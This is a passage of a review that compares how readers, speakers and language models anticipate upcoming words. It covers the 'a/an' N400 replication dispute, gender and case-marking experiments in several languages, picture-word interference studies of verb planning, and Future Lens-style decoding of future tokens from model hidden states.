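The dispute was partly about whether the replication had copied the original study's methods. DeLong and colleagues disclosed afterwards that they had corrected for the half second before each word and had mixed 116 other sentences, called fillers, in with the 80. They had mentioned neither step in their 2005 report. The replication had no fillers.

Yan and colleagues argue that this could matter, because readers adapt when their expectations often fail during an experiment, but they admit that the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Half of the original fillers also had an unexpected ending, which should have discouraged prediction in 2005. But none of those endings came after "a" or "an", so indefinite articles were a more reliable guide in 2005 than in the replication. Nieuwland and colleagues reply that a run of sentences that all contain an article and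 a noun should, if anything, encourage people to predict nouns.

Yan and colleagues raised the more interesting objection, which is about the measure. They replaced cloze probability with surprisal, its negative logarithm. On this scale a drop from 2% to 1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 50%, and other research suggests that reading difficulty follows surprisal more closely than raw probability. With only this change, they found a significant article effect in the replication's own data (p = 0.015), and by their count it held in eight of the nine laboratories.

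But surprisal is most sensitive to small probabilities, which cloze tests measure badly. Only 44 people supplied continuations for the articles, so the smallest share above zero was one in 44, or 2.3%. About a fifth of the articles had a cloze probability of exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so Yan and colleagues had to add a small amount to every count. Nieuwland and colleagues found that the result depended on these zero items, and that the effect reversed direction without them. Taking the logarithm also strengthened the spurious trend before the article (p = 0.058). Yan and colleagues had themselves reported that the article effect was no longer significant with the half-second correction that DeLong and colleagues had used.

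In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) combined the original data with two follow-up experiments from the same laboratory, for a total of 88 readers, 320 contexts and 12,043 usable readings of an article. They fitted statistical models at every moment from 1.5 seconds before the article to 1.5 seconds after it, instead of choosing one time window. Adding cloze probability improved the fit between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the article, mainly at the back of the head, but made no consistent difference before the article.

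At the strongest electrodes, the effect was about 0.3 microvolts for each standard deviation of cloze probability, or roughly 0.75 microvolts over the full range from 0 to 100%. That total isn't directly comparable with the replication's 0.29, which was an average over six electrodes and a longer window. Under this analysis, the 2005 data alone gave no clear evidence, so the support comes mostly from the follow-ups. Urbach and colleagues call the work exploratory and accept that any effect is small.

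Behavioural evidence also offers some support. In a maze task, readers see two words at each step and pick the one that continues the sentence. They are slower to pick an unexpected article, though having to choose at every word may encourage more prediction than ordinary reading does.

### Why "an" does not rule out "kite"

An adjective can come between the article and the noun. The boy could fly "an old kite", so a reader who expected "kite" can still expect it after "an". Nieuwland and colleagues report that in two large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" in only 33% of cases. They suggest that readers may therefore predict the noun without predicting its position, or may revise the position they expect without revising the meaning. In either case, an unexpected article would produce little response, however strongly the reader had predicted a kite.

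Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that the sentence will eventually mention a kite with probability 0.9 and an airplane with 0.1. An adjective comes first two times in three, and one adjective in five starts with a vowel sound, whatever the noun. Then

$$P(\text{an}\mid\text{kite})=\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.2\approx 0.13,\qquad P(\text{an}\mid\text{airplane})=\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.2\approx 0.47$$

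The overall probability of "an" is about 0.17, so its surprisal is 2.6 bits. After "an", the probability of a kite is still 0.72, and the shift in expectations about the noun, measured as Bayesian surprise, is only about 0.18 bits. Without adjectives, both quantities would be 3.3 bits.

The 33% figure is for English in general, and adjectives are probably rarer in these contexts, since 89% of people wrote "kite" straight after "a". Still, the arithmetic helps to interpret the replication. If readers had linked the context directly to "a", as in the co-occurrence account, "an" should have surprised them whether or not an adjective followed. A tiny response fits better with readers who track the noun, or who predict nothing. This argument assumes that the N400 would reflect surprise at an article, which is uncertain because the N400 is a measure of meaning.

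*Change in a probabilistic representation of meaning can account for N400 effects* (Rabovsky, 2020) tested the role of adjectives in a small neural network. The network reads a sentence word by word and learns to answer questions about who acts in the event, what the action is and what it affects. One layer represents the event so far, and the simulated N400 is the total change in that layer when a new word arrives.

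Rabovsky trained ten copies of the network on 800,000 artificial sentences each. In one version, when a man waters something, it is "a pine" 70% of the time and "an oak" 30%, and the noun always directly follows the article. After "The man waters", the network gave some probability to both trees. The word "an" then changed the event layer more than "a" did. The effect was clear (1.87 standard deviations) but smaller than the effect at nouns in an earlier simulation (2.71).

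In the other version, an adjective always separated the article from the noun, and the article carried no information about which noun would come. The effect vanished, with the average difference falling from 0.085 to 0.0009. The network still predicted a pine, but "an" was no longer evidence against that prediction.

Readers may also learn during an experiment that articles are unreliable. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* offers this as a possible explanation for an earlier failed replication by Ito and colleagues, who included implausible and ungrammatical filler sentences.

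### What a response to "an" would show

If the small article effect is real, "an" could be violating a prediction about the form of the article, the form of the noun, or the meaning of the noun. Yan and colleagues distinguish these possibilities and favour the last, because the N400 normally reflects meaning. On this view, the reader expects a noun that means "kite", and "an" makes other meanings more likely.

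Rabovsky's network takes each word as a single input unit and predicts features of meaning, with no information about how words sound. It learned that "an" goes with oaks just as it could have learned any other clue. So an article effect doesn't prove that people predict the sound of the noun, although that was the most celebrated conclusion of the 2005 experiment. Rabovsky adds that people may well predict sounds, and that earlier brain responses might provide the evidence.

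The network's lookahead is also spread over several nouns. Before the article, it represents pine and oak together, roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the co-occurrence account remains possible, though they think it would not explain the N400-like shape of the response. But that shape is less clear than their description suggests, because they also describe a later reanalysis of the 2005 data by DeLong and colleagues in which the article effect, unlike the effect at the noun, peaked at the front of the head between 254 and 357 milliseconds.

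Other attempts to detect whether people predict sounds have had mixed results. Poulton and Nieuwland (2022), in *Can You Hear What's Coming*, failed to replicate an early brain response to spoken words whose sounds don't match the expected word, despite testing 48 listeners, more than twice as many as in earlier studies. *Predicting phonological information in language comprehension* reports an experiment that doesn't rely on a mismatch. It used four-character Chinese idioms, some pairs of which end in the same syllable. Brain activity was more alike within these pairs than between idioms with different endings, even before the shared syllable appeared.

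That is good evidence that the brain can represent an upcoming sound. But people memorize idioms as fixed strings, so this is like a model having stored "an accountant" as one long word. It is little evidence that readers also anticipate the sound of a noun they have to work out from a description.

### Gender in Spanish, Dutch and German

Gender agreement avoids most of the problem with adjectives. Spanish "una" requires a feminine noun even when adjectives come between them, so it rules out a masculine noun such as "costal" ("sack"). In the arithmetic above, the surprise at the article and the shift in expectations about the noun become equal again. If readers predict nouns, the evidence should be clearer with gendered articles than with "a" and "an".

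Wicha and colleagues carried out the first studies of this kind in Spanish. If a sentence led people to expect "canasta" ("basket"), the article "una" fitted and "un" didn't. According to Urbach and colleagues' summary of the results, the brain responded differently to the two articles. The wrong article produced a negative response like an N400 when a drawing stood in for the noun, but a positive response between about 500 and 700 milliseconds when the noun was a written word. The different responses to the articles suggest that people had some expectation about the coming noun, but the change from negative to positive makes it hard to say which process the electrodes recorded.

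Van Berkum and colleagues (2005) used Dutch adjective endings to test whether people predict nouns. After "een" ("a"), a Dutch adjective usually ends in "-e" before a common-gender noun ("een grote", "a big") and has no ending before a neuter one ("een groot"). People listened to short stories that made one noun very likely, then heard an adjective with the right or wrong ending for that noun. The wrong ending produced a different brain response before they heard the noun. It also slowed people who read the stories word by word at their own pace.

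The effect disappeared when Van Berkum and colleagues removed the story and presented the final sentence alone. This rules out the simplest version of the co-occurrence account, in which the ending follows from the few words just before it. The ending could still be linked to the story as a whole, and that is the version that matters for a language model, which has the whole story in its context.

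Kochari and Flecken (2019) also found no reliable effect when they repeated a related experiment on Dutch articles.

Fleur and colleagues (2020) tested whether Dutch readers predict the article or the noun. The Dutch words for "the" ("de" and "het") show gender, but "een" ("a") does not. Some stories led readers to expect a phrase like "het boek" ("the book"), and others "een boek" ("a book"). All the stories then continued with "de" or "het". If readers predict only the article, the gender of "de" or "het" should make little difference when they expected "een".

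A first experiment with 48 readers was inconclusive on this point. In a second, with 80, Fleur and colleagues found signs of both kinds of prediction. Part of the response to the wrong gender depended on whether readers had expected a definite article. But readers also responded to the wrong gender when they had expected "een", which suggests that they had predicted the noun and had to revise that prediction.

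This is probably the best attempt to test the co-occurrence account on readers, but it may not rule that account out. Suppose that after a story that favours "een boek", the probability of the next word is 0.90 for "een", 0.08 for "het" and 0.02 for "de". Both definite articles are unlikely, but "de" has 2 bits more surprisal than "het". If the brain's response follows surprisal, a reader who had learned only how often each article follows such stories would also show a gender effect.

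Nicenboim, Vasishth and Rösler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension*, studied the question in German. They used the accusative, where German articles have a different form for each gender. The negative response tended to be larger when the article's gender was more unexpected, as predicted, but the result was inconclusive even with 120 readers.

They then combined their data with the public data from other recent experiments, including the nine-laboratory replication. This meta-analysis showed a fairly clear but very small effect of the article's predictability. Pooling works here because many of the individual experiments showed an effect in the same direction but had too little data to distinguish it from zero.

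Rabovsky predicts a larger effect for gender than for "a" and "an", because an article must still match the noun's gender when an adjective comes between them. The meta-analysis found no evidence for or against such a difference. It did not include the earlier Spanish experiments, most of which had reported reliable effects. A difference between languages would also be very hard to detect when the main effect is this small.

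Haeuser and Borovsky (2025), in *Got it right up front*, varied the gap in likelihood between the two most likely nouns and looked at reading times. People read the gender-marked article faster when the gap was large and more slowly when it was small, regardless of how predictable the article itself was. They conclude that readers predict several nouns in parallel and weight them by likelihood.

This result fits poorly with the co-occurrence account, under which reading times should follow the probability of the article. It also favours the view that readers keep a weighted set of nouns in mind rather than committing to one. However, sentences with two close candidates are more uncertain in general, and readers may simply slow down in uncertain sentences without having any particular nouns in mind.

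People also use gender in the other direction, from the article to the noun. *Online-Processing of Grammatical Gender in Noun-Phrase Decoding* reports that most German children in third and fourth grade looked towards the picture with the matching gender as soon as they heard the article. A following adjective with its own gender ending did not make them more certain. A model needs this skill after it has written the article, but the result doesn't show that the children had expected a noun before hearing the article.

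### Chinese classifiers

Kwon, Sturt and Liu (2017) used the same design with Chinese classifiers. Their sentences led readers to expect a particular noun, and the classifier before it either matched that noun or didn't. Classifiers that didn't match produced a larger N400.

A classifier can rule out far more nouns than an article can, so it should conflict more strongly with a prediction. But it also has some meaning of its own. "Tiáo", for example, goes with long, thin things such as rivers and fish. If a story is about a horse and the next word is "tiáo", the N400 may come partly from the clash between horses and long, thin things. That clash can arise as the reader integrates the word with the story, which doesn't require prediction. "A" and "an" can't produce such a clash, which made them attractive for testing prediction.

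The title *Predicting semantic features in Chinese* describes predicting features of meaning, which is weaker than predicting one word. A reader who expects "some large animal" would already find many classifiers odd. The co-occurrence account also fits this case well, since stories about riding could be associated with "pǐ" just as descriptions of accountants could be associated with "an".

### Case markers and the verb at the end

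People often use case markers to predict a role or a verb. In Japanese, the verb comes last, so a listener hears every case marker in the clause before the verb. Kamide, Altmann and Haywood (2003) used this in an experiment where listeners looked at a picture of a waitress, a customer and a hamburger while they heard one of two kinds of sentence. One began "waitress-ga customer-ni", with the customer in the dative, and went on to say that she merrily brought him a hamburger. The other began "waitress-ga customer-o", with the customer in the accusative, and said that she merrily teased him.

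After "customer-ni", people looked more at the hamburger while they were still hearing "merrily", before they had heard "hamburger" or a verb. The two sentences contained the same nouns up to that point, so the listeners must have used the case marker rather than an association between waitresses and hamburgers.

It is less certain what the listeners predicted. The dative suggests that the customer will receive something, and the hamburger is the obvious thing in the picture for a waitress to give. A listener who expects only the role of "the thing that someone hands over" would look at the hamburger without having predicted the word "hamburger" or any particular verb. So the experiment shows that people can anticipate a role before the verb, but not whether they anticipate anything more specific.

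Kamide, Scheepers and Altmann (2003) ran a related experiment in German, with a picture that included a hare, a cabbage and a fox. "Der Hase frisst gleich" means that the hare will soon eat something, and listeners looked towards the cabbage. "Den Hasen frisst gleich" means that something will soon eat the hare, and they looked towards the fox. Both sentences have the same verb, and it comes early, so this time listeners didn't have to predict it. They combined the case marking on "hare" with the meaning of "eat" and what they knew about hares and foxes.

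Both experiments have a weakness. *Prediction in reading* points out that a picture limits what a speaker is likely to mention, so it is unclear whether listeners anticipate from the language or from the scene. In the waitress experiment, the picture narrows the things a person could bring from thousands to about one, whereas a model that reads plain text has no picture to narrow the options.

These experiments don't test the co-occurrence account, because they supply the agreeing form. They show that people use "ni" to predict what comes later. A model that writes "ni" instead has to choose the marker based on a verb it hasn't written yet. Someone could be very good at predicting what follows "ni" without ever choosing a marker this way.

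Levy and Keller (2013) tracked people's eyes as they read German clauses with the verb at the end. In main clauses, people read the final verb faster when a dative phrase came before it. In relative clauses, the dative phrase alone also helped, but the dative together with another added phrase slowed readers down. Levy and Keller conclude that each extra phrase gives the reader more information about the coming verb, but is also one more thing to keep in memory until the verb arrives.

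The speed-up is consistent with readers predicting a category of verb. A dative phrase makes verbs that take a dative, such as verbs of giving or hiding, more likely without singling out one of them. But Levy and Keller measured the response at the verb, after it had appeared, so some of the speed-up could come from the verb being easier to integrate into the sentence. Co-occurrence could also account for some of it, since a reader who had only learned which kinds of verb tend to follow a dative would speed up in the same way.

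### Language-model surprisal and the N400

A language model's surprisal can stand in for cloze probability in these analyses. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) compared how well GPT-3's surprisal and simpler measures of how similar a word's meaning is to the words before it predict the N400 at the last word of a sentence. Surprisal predicted it best, and they argue that surprisal accounts for several N400 effects that other researchers had attributed to separate causes.

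Their test concerned final words, not articles, but the method would also suit the dispute about "a" and "an". Much of that dispute concerned articles that none of the 44 people had chosen, all of which received a cloze probability of zero. A model might give "an" a probability of 2% in one context and 0.01% in another, so researchers would not need to add an arbitrary amount before taking the logarithm.

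A model could also help estimate how far each article shifts the odds of the nouns that may follow, which adjectives complicate. An experimenter could have the model continue "to fly a" and "to fly an" many times and count the nouns that eventually appear. Where adjectives are common, this shift can be much smaller than the surprisal of the article. If the N400 at the article followed the shift more closely than the surprisal, that would be evidence that readers' responses to the article depend on what they expect the noun to be.

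The comparison would tell researchers about readers, and much less about the model, whose output probabilities don't reveal how it computed them.

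## How early speakers choose the noun and the final verb

Speakers and language models, unlike readers, have to produce "an" before the noun that makes it correct. Experiments on speaking can therefore test whether people choose the later word before they choose the form that depends on it.

Speakers have an advantage because they usually know what they want to say. In most of these experiments they describe a picture, and someone looking at a giraffe knows it is a giraffe before saying "a". But speakers still have to find the words, and they can start talking before they have found them all. Experimenters try to work out which words a speaker has found before starting to talk.

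### Picture-word interference

The usual method is *picture-word interference*. Speakers describe a picture while trying to ignore a distracting word shown on the picture or played through headphones. A distractor slows them down if it is close in meaning to the word they are retrieving. For example, when a picture shows a girl laughing, people take longer to say "laugh" if the distractor is "cry" than if it is "swim".

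This method can test lookahead when the word comes late in a sentence. If a related distractor makes the speaker start the sentence later, the speaker was probably retrieving the late word before saying anything. If it causes no delay, the speaker may not have retrieved the word yet.

*Exploring the Time Course of Lexical Access in Language Production* (Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt, 1990) used the method to test the theory that people retrieve a word in two stages, first its *lemma*, which contains its meaning and grammar, and then its sound. A German speaker who has the lemma of "Löffel" ("spoon") has its gender and can choose "der" to agree with it. An English speaker choosing between "a" and "an" needs the first sound of the next word, which becomes available later.

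Meyer (1996), in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, measured how far ahead speakers plan at each stage. Dutch speakers described pairs of objects with sentences like "the arrow is next to the bag". They started later when a distractor word was related in meaning to either noun. A distractor that sounded like "arrow" helped them start sooner, but one that sounded like "bag" made no difference. So they had apparently retrieved both lemmas before they started speaking, but only the first noun's sound. This may overstate how far ahead people normally plan because, as Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015) point out in *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, the speakers used the same sentence pattern throughout.

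Picture-word interference is more like an intervention on a model than like a probe, because the experimenter disturbs the retrieval of one word and observes the effect. The method shows when speakers retrieve a word, but not that the word determines the form of an earlier one.

### Articles that match the noun

German speakers take longer to say "die Katze" ("the cat") when a distractor noun has a different gender. In *Representation and selection of determiners with phonological variants*, Bürki, Besana and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in Germanic languages. The delay does not appear in Romance languages where the article depends on both the noun's gender and the sound of the next word.

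In *Grammatical gender in noun phrase production*, Schriefers and Teruel (2000) take up Miozzo and Caramazza's 1999 proposal that speakers select the article at different times in different languages. In Italian, the article depends on the sound of the next word as well as the noun's gender. "The student" is "lo studente", but "the good student" is "il bravo studente". The speaker therefore has to wait until the sound of the next word is ready, and by then, on this account, the distractor's gender no longer interferes. A German speaker doesn't need the sound and can choose the article earlier, while the distractor is still active.

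If this is right, Italian speakers look ahead to the sound of the next word, and German speakers look ahead to the gender of the noun. But the evidence for late selection is mostly that studies found no effect, and that could have other causes.

Psychologists also disagree about whether articles compete with each other. In *Grammatical and nongrammatical contributions to closed-class word selection*, Alario, Ayora and colleagues used articles as the distractors, for instance by printing the masculine "le" on a picture that French speakers had to name as "la table". Speakers were faster when the distractor had the right gender, but Alario and colleagues attributed this to noun retrieval. In five experiments, a distractor more similar to the correct article never slowed speakers down more than a less similar one. The researchers concluded that speakers don't select articles by competition.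 The dispute has limited bearing on lookahead, because on either view the speaker is processing the noun before saying the article.

English allows a sharper test because an adjective can come between the article and the noun. In "a purple elephant", the article depends on "purple", so "elephant" should not affect it. Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010), in *A purple giraffe is faster than a purple elephant*, compared phrases whose article is the one the noun would take on its own with phrases whose article is not. "Giraffe" alone takes "a", so "a purple giraffe" is a match and "an orange giraffe" is a mismatch. "A purple elephant" is also a mismatch, because "elephant" alone takes "an".

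Speakers were slower to start when the noun on its own would take a different form of the article from the one the adjective required, as in "a purple elephant". The same was true of "the", which English speakers often pronounce "thee" before a vowel. Since "a purple giraffe" and "a purple elephant" start with the same two words, the delay must come from something about the animal. Elephants being harder to recognise can't fully explain it, because "giraffe" also caused a delay when it came after "orange".

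Spalek and colleagues conclude that a noun automatically activates the form of its own article, which can then compete with the form that the phrase needs. A speaker who says "a purple elephant" must therefore have been retrieving "elephant" before saying "a", two words earlier. The adjective still determined which article was correct, and the noun only affected how quickly the speaker could start. Similarly, a language model that strongly represents "elephant" might give "an" too much probability even when "purple" is about to follow.

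It is less clear whether speakers had prepared the first sound of "elephant". *Phonologically Driven Variability* distinguishes two theories of words like "a" and "an". Speakers either store both forms or store one and derive the other by a rule. If they store both, "elephant" might activate "an" through long association, before the speaker has retrieved any of its sounds. That would fit Meyer's finding that speakers had not yet prepared the sound of the later noun "bag", although "bag" was further away than "elephant" and in a separate phrase.

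Dutch diminutives provide some evidence for this kind of association. They always take the neuter article "het", so "the peanut" is "de pinda" but "the little peanut" is "het pindaatje". *Determiner competition in the production of noun phrases* reports that the basic noun's article competes with the diminutive's when the two differ. For nouns like "geweer" ("gun"), which take "het" in both forms, speakers produced both forms equally fast. The competition also disappeared for nouns that people use mostly in the diminutive, so it seems to depend on how often speakers have used each combination. However, this association is between an article and a noun the speaker has already begun to retrieve, whereas the co-occurrence account links the article to the context.

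### German verbs at the end of the clause

Verbs are a harder test because a speaker describing a picture has to name the things in it early but may not need the verb until the end. Several influential theories nevertheless hold that speakers retrieve the verb's lemma first. The lemma specifies which participant becomes the subject and which the object, and in German this affects the form of their articles.

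Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998), in *Producing Simple Sentences*, tested this with 24 pictures of simple events. Before each picture, speakers heard the beginning of a sentence, which they had to complete by describing the picture. After "Auf dem nächsten Bild sieht man, wie" ("In the next picture you see how"), German puts the verb last, as in "der Mann die Tür öffnet" ("the man opens the door"). After "Und auf dem nächsten Bild" ("And in the next picture"), it puts the verb first, as in "öffnet der Mann die Tür". The distractor was either a verb similar in meaning to the one in the sentence, such as "close" for "open", or an unrelated verb. Sixteen people took part in each experiment with distractors.

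The table gives the average time in milliseconds before people started to speak, for sentences with an object.

| Experiment | Position of the verb | Related distractor | Unrelated distractor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor appears with the picture | first | 994 | 920 | 74 |
| | last | 870 | 880 | −10 |
| Distractor appears 200 ms later | first | 1021 | 943 | 78 |
| | last | 860 | 871 | −11 |
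| Speakers have less practice | first | 947 | 910 | 37 |
| | last | 868 | 859 | 9 |
| No sentence beginning, ordinary word order | after the subject | 869 | 868 | 1 |

A related verb delayed speakers only when the verb came first. The small differences in the other rows are not statistically significant. Speakers paused or hesitated in about 2% of sentences whether the verb came first or last, so they weren't just saying the subject early and then stalling. Schriefers and colleagues also measured how long each sentence lasted in the third experiment, and found that a related distractor didn't make people speak more slowly before a final verb.

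The method can miss a verb that the speaker is certainly preparing. In sentences without an object, a related verb caused no delay even when the verb came first, though a speaker whose first word is "laughs" must have retrieved that verb. Schriefers and colleagues suggest that speakers planned these sentences in the usual order, with the subject first, and then rearranged them, which gave the interference time to fade. They call this explanation speculative.

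Speakers could easily have chosen the right case before retrieving the verb, using only the event in the picture. The subject was always a living being, the object was always a thing, and every verb took an ordinary accusative object, so speakers could give the nominative to the one acting and the accusative to the thing acted on.

This shortcut would not always work. "Helfen" ("to help") takes a dative object and "unterstützen" ("to support") takes an accusative one, but both verbs could describe the same scene. A speaker would have to choose between them before saying "dem Mann" or "den Mann". The experiments included no such pairs, so they can't show when speakers retrieve a verb whose meaning doesn't determine the object's case.

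Speakers also appear to use the verb's grammar when they have it. When the verb came first, a distractor verb that takes no object slowed them down by 61 milliseconds in the second experiment and 37 in the third. Schriefers and colleagues conclude that speakers can assign case from either the event or the verb.

A speaker may start with the wrong case and have to repair it. Schriefers and colleagues give the example "Der Mann, den habe ich im Zug gesehen" ("The man, I saw him on the train"). "Der Mann" is nominative, as if it were the subject, but the man turns out to be the object, and the accusative "den" corrects the case. The sentence sounds natural in German, so a listener might not notice the repair.

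### Japanese verbs and their objects

The German experiments measured when people began to speak, and the sentences with a final verb always began with the subject. Speakers could have retrieved the verb while saying "der Mann", in time to choose the form of the object. Momma and colleagues tested this possibility in Japanese, which lets speakers leave out the subject. A complete sentence can therefore begin with its object, as in "neko-o naderu" ("pets the cat"), or with its subject, as in "inu-ga hoeru" ("the dog howls"). The particle "o" marks the object, and "ga" marks the subject.

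Twenty-four students at Hiroshima University described 24 pictures, 12 of each kind, each with a distractor verb printed on top. For "naderu" ("pet"), the related distractor was "sasuru" ("rub"). Every distractor also served as an unrelated word for another picture, so differences in length or frequency couldn't explain the results.

Two preliminary experiments checked the materials. When people said only the verb, related distractors slowed them by 33 milliseconds for verbs with an object and 26 for verbs without one. When they named only the nouns, the distractors made no reliable difference. Any delay in whole sentences should therefore come from retrieving the verb.

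In the main experiment, people took 764 milliseconds to start object-first sentences when the distractor was related and 736 when it was not. For subject-first sentences, the times were 766 and 764. Momma and colleagues conclude that speakers select the verb before they say its object, but not before they say its subject.

The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak. The delay of 28 milliseconds was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of sentence was just short of significance (p = 0.054), and a stricter analysis gave p = 0.14. A separate analysis of how much the response times varied did find a significant difference. An earlier English experiment reported that speakers plan the verb before the subject, but Momma and colleagues argue that its distractors were poorly matched, and they did not find the effect in 36 English speakers.

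It is also uncertain why speakers would retrieve the verb before the object. They may need the verb to choose the case marker, which would make this a clear example of lookahead for an agreeing form. But they may instead plan the verb and object together whatever the marker, because the two form a grammatical phrase and are closely related in meaning. The experiment didn't compare verbs that require "o" with verbs that require "ni", so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

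### When the subject's form depends on the verb

A Japanese or German subject usually has the same case whatever the verb, so the speaker can begin before choosing the verb. Speakers of some other languages can't do this, because those languages have an *ergative* case, a special marker for a participant who acts. In Basque, the subject of "dance" takes the ergative ending, but the subject of "fall" does not. Since the verb normally comes last, a Basque speaker has to know what kind of verb is coming before finishing the first noun phrase.

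In Hindi, experimenters can compare sentences where the subject's form depends on the verb with sentences where it doesn't. In sentences about completed events, the subject takes the marker "ne" if the verb has an object. "The gardener planted trees" needs "ne" after "gardener", but "the gardener crouched" does not. In sentences about ongoing events, neither subject takes "ne", so the speaker can say "the gardener" before choosing the verb.

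Sauppe, Choudhary and colleagues (2021), in *Neural signatures of syntactic variation in speech planning*, had 50 Hindi speakers describe the same pictures, half describing the events as completed and half as ongoing. The experimenters tracked the speakers' eye movements and recorded their brain activity with EEG during the first 800 milliseconds after each picture appeared. Speakers can look mostly at the gardener if they only need to name that person, but they need to look at the rest of the scene too if they have to work out who is doing what to whom.

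Between 200 and 800 milliseconds, speakers who needed "ne" looked less at the person acting and more at the rest of the picture. Sauppe and colleagues conclude that these speakers had to commit early to a type of sentence because of the marker. This is a weaker commitment than choosing a verb, since a speaker can use "ne" correctly by knowing that the verb will have an object, without knowing whether the verb will be "plant" or "water".

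The two groups took about the same time to start speaking, which suggests that the tasks were similarly difficult. But one group had to think of the events as finished and the other as unfinished, and Sauppe and colleagues can't entirely rule out that this difference affected where people looked.

*Cross-linguistic differences in case marking shape neural power dynamics and gaze behavior* (Egurtzegi, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 speakers of Basque with 26 speakers of Swiss German, which normally leaves subjects unmarked. Both groups completed the phrase "What has happened here is that", which puts the verb last in both languages. The Basque speakers' gaze on the person acting peaked later, at about 500 milliseconds, because they spent longer dividing their attention between that person and the rest of the scene.

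This early planning did not delay their speech. Basque speakers started sentences with a marked subject after 1,968 milliseconds on average, and sentences with an unmarked one after 2,024. German speakers averaged 2,049 milliseconds for sentences with an object and 2,062 for those without. Egurtzegi and colleagues suggest that speakers started the marked sentences sooner because the marker leaves fewer alternative plans to compete.

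They acknowledge that Basque speakers might not need to choose a particular verb at the start. A speaker could settle on a class of verbs that take the ergative and pick one later. They also connect their results with English experiments by Momma and others, in which speakers retrieved the verb earlier when the subject underwent the event than when it performed an action. So early retrieval may depend on how closely a participant is tied to the verb, not just on whether it is the subject.

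The eye movements in the two studies are consistent, but the brain recordings are harder to reconcile. Both studies measured the theta rhythm, a slow brain wave of roughly four to seven cycles per second. In Hindi, it increased more among people describing events as ongoing, which Sauppe and colleagues interpret as a sign of keeping several sentence plans in memory. In Basque, it increased more for sentences with a marked subject, which Egurtzegi and colleagues interpret as a sign of retrieving information about the verb's participants. Because increases in theta can be interpreted in such different ways, they add little support to the account of early commitment.

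Eye movements can be ambiguous as well. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension*, which compares Basque with Spanish, suggests that ergative marking could make speakers look more at the person acting, because they have to establish that someone is acting. Having to decide early could therefore produce either pattern.

A 2026 conference abstract by Sauppe, Norcliffe and colleagues, *Gaze behaviour reveals how cross-linguistic differences in case alignment shape the dynamics*, reports the same pattern found in Hindi and Basque. It compared 45 speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, with 56 speakers of Japanese. The Yélî Dnye speakers divided their attention more widely in the first 800 milliseconds. Yélî Dnye marks the acting participant of every verb that takes an object, whereas in Hindi the marker depends on whether the event is complete, and in Basque it depends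 on the individual verb. Sauppe and colleagues conclude that the ergative marker itself causes the early planning, although speakers of such different languages may also look at pictures differently for other reasons.

### How far the comparison with models goes

How far ahead people plan seems to depend on what they are planning. Their knowledge of the event they are describing extends furthest, often to the end of the sentence. They choose the type of verb early if the first noun phrase depends on it, but they may not retrieve the particular verb until they come to its object. They prepare the sounds of words even less far ahead. If models are at all similar, a model might represent "a verb that takes the dative" well before it represents "helfen", and a search for the particular verb would miss this.

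But speakers in these experiments get the event from a picture, while a model that continues a text has to infer what comes next from the words so far. The closest equivalent for a model is a task like translation, where the content is already in the prompt. Even the purple elephant experiment gives speakers the animal, so it tests when they retrieve the word for it, not whether they can anticipate an animal that nobody has mentioned.

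A speaker who has trouble finding a verb can wait before starting, and most of the evidence in these experiments consists of such delays. But a standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the choice is. A competing noun or verb can't delay the model's article, so an experimenter has to look for interference in the probabilities or the hidden states.

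A speaker can silently choose "helfen" over an equally good verb and therefore say the dative "dem". In a model, random sampling may instead pick the case marker first, which then limits the choice of verb.

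## Decoding the coming noun from a model's hidden state and steering it

Psychologists have to infer from delays and eye movements whether a speaker has retrieved "elephant" before saying its article. With an open language model, researchers can record every hidden state directly, or change one and run the model from there.

*Steering* means adding something to a hidden state, or replacing part of it, and observing how the output changes. Only this kind of intervention can show that a representation of the noun causes the model's choice of article, and the evidence is less specific if the change also alters other information in the hidden state.

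### Reading the word after next

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much information a single hidden state contains about words beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain information about "York".

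To find out, they trained a linear map from the hidden state at one position to the final hidden state at the next:

$$f(h_t^{\ell})\approx h_{t+1}^{L}$$

Here $t$ is the position of "in", $\ell$ is the layer the map starts from and $L$ is the last layer. The model computes $h_{t+1}^{L}$ only once "New" is in the text, and uses it to predict "York". The map estimates this state without receiving "New". The model's own output step then converts the estimate into a guess at the word after next.

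Pal and colleagues trained their maps on 100,000 positions and tested them on 1,000 others, all where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. At the best layer, the linear map in *Future Lens* guessed the model's prediction for the token after next in 29.2% of cases, compared with 20.1% using counts of common word pairs. For the two tokens after that, the map's accuracy fell to 19.0% and 15.8%.

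They also transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and let the model continue. If the state at "in" contains "New York City", the model might generate text about New York. Accuracy was 20.8%, about the same as with the word pairs. When they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained for the purpose, accuracy rose to 48.4%.

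The higher figure is harder to interpret because the transplanted state passes through GPT-J's remaining layers, which can process it further. Those layers might produce "York" from a state that contained only "the location of Madison Square Garden". A linear map can do much less of this processing, so its successes are better evidence that the state already contained the word.

Accuracy also rose sharply with the model's confidence in its prediction. With the trained vectors, accuracy was 26% when confidence was below 30%, and 95% when confidence was above 90%. Names like "New York" did not explain the result, since accuracy on them was slightly below average.

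### One direction for "a" and "an"

Kim and Lee adapted the linear map to articles, working mainly with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. A model that chooses an article by looking ahead needs to represent which article each word takes, so they first looked for this information in each token's *embedding*, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.

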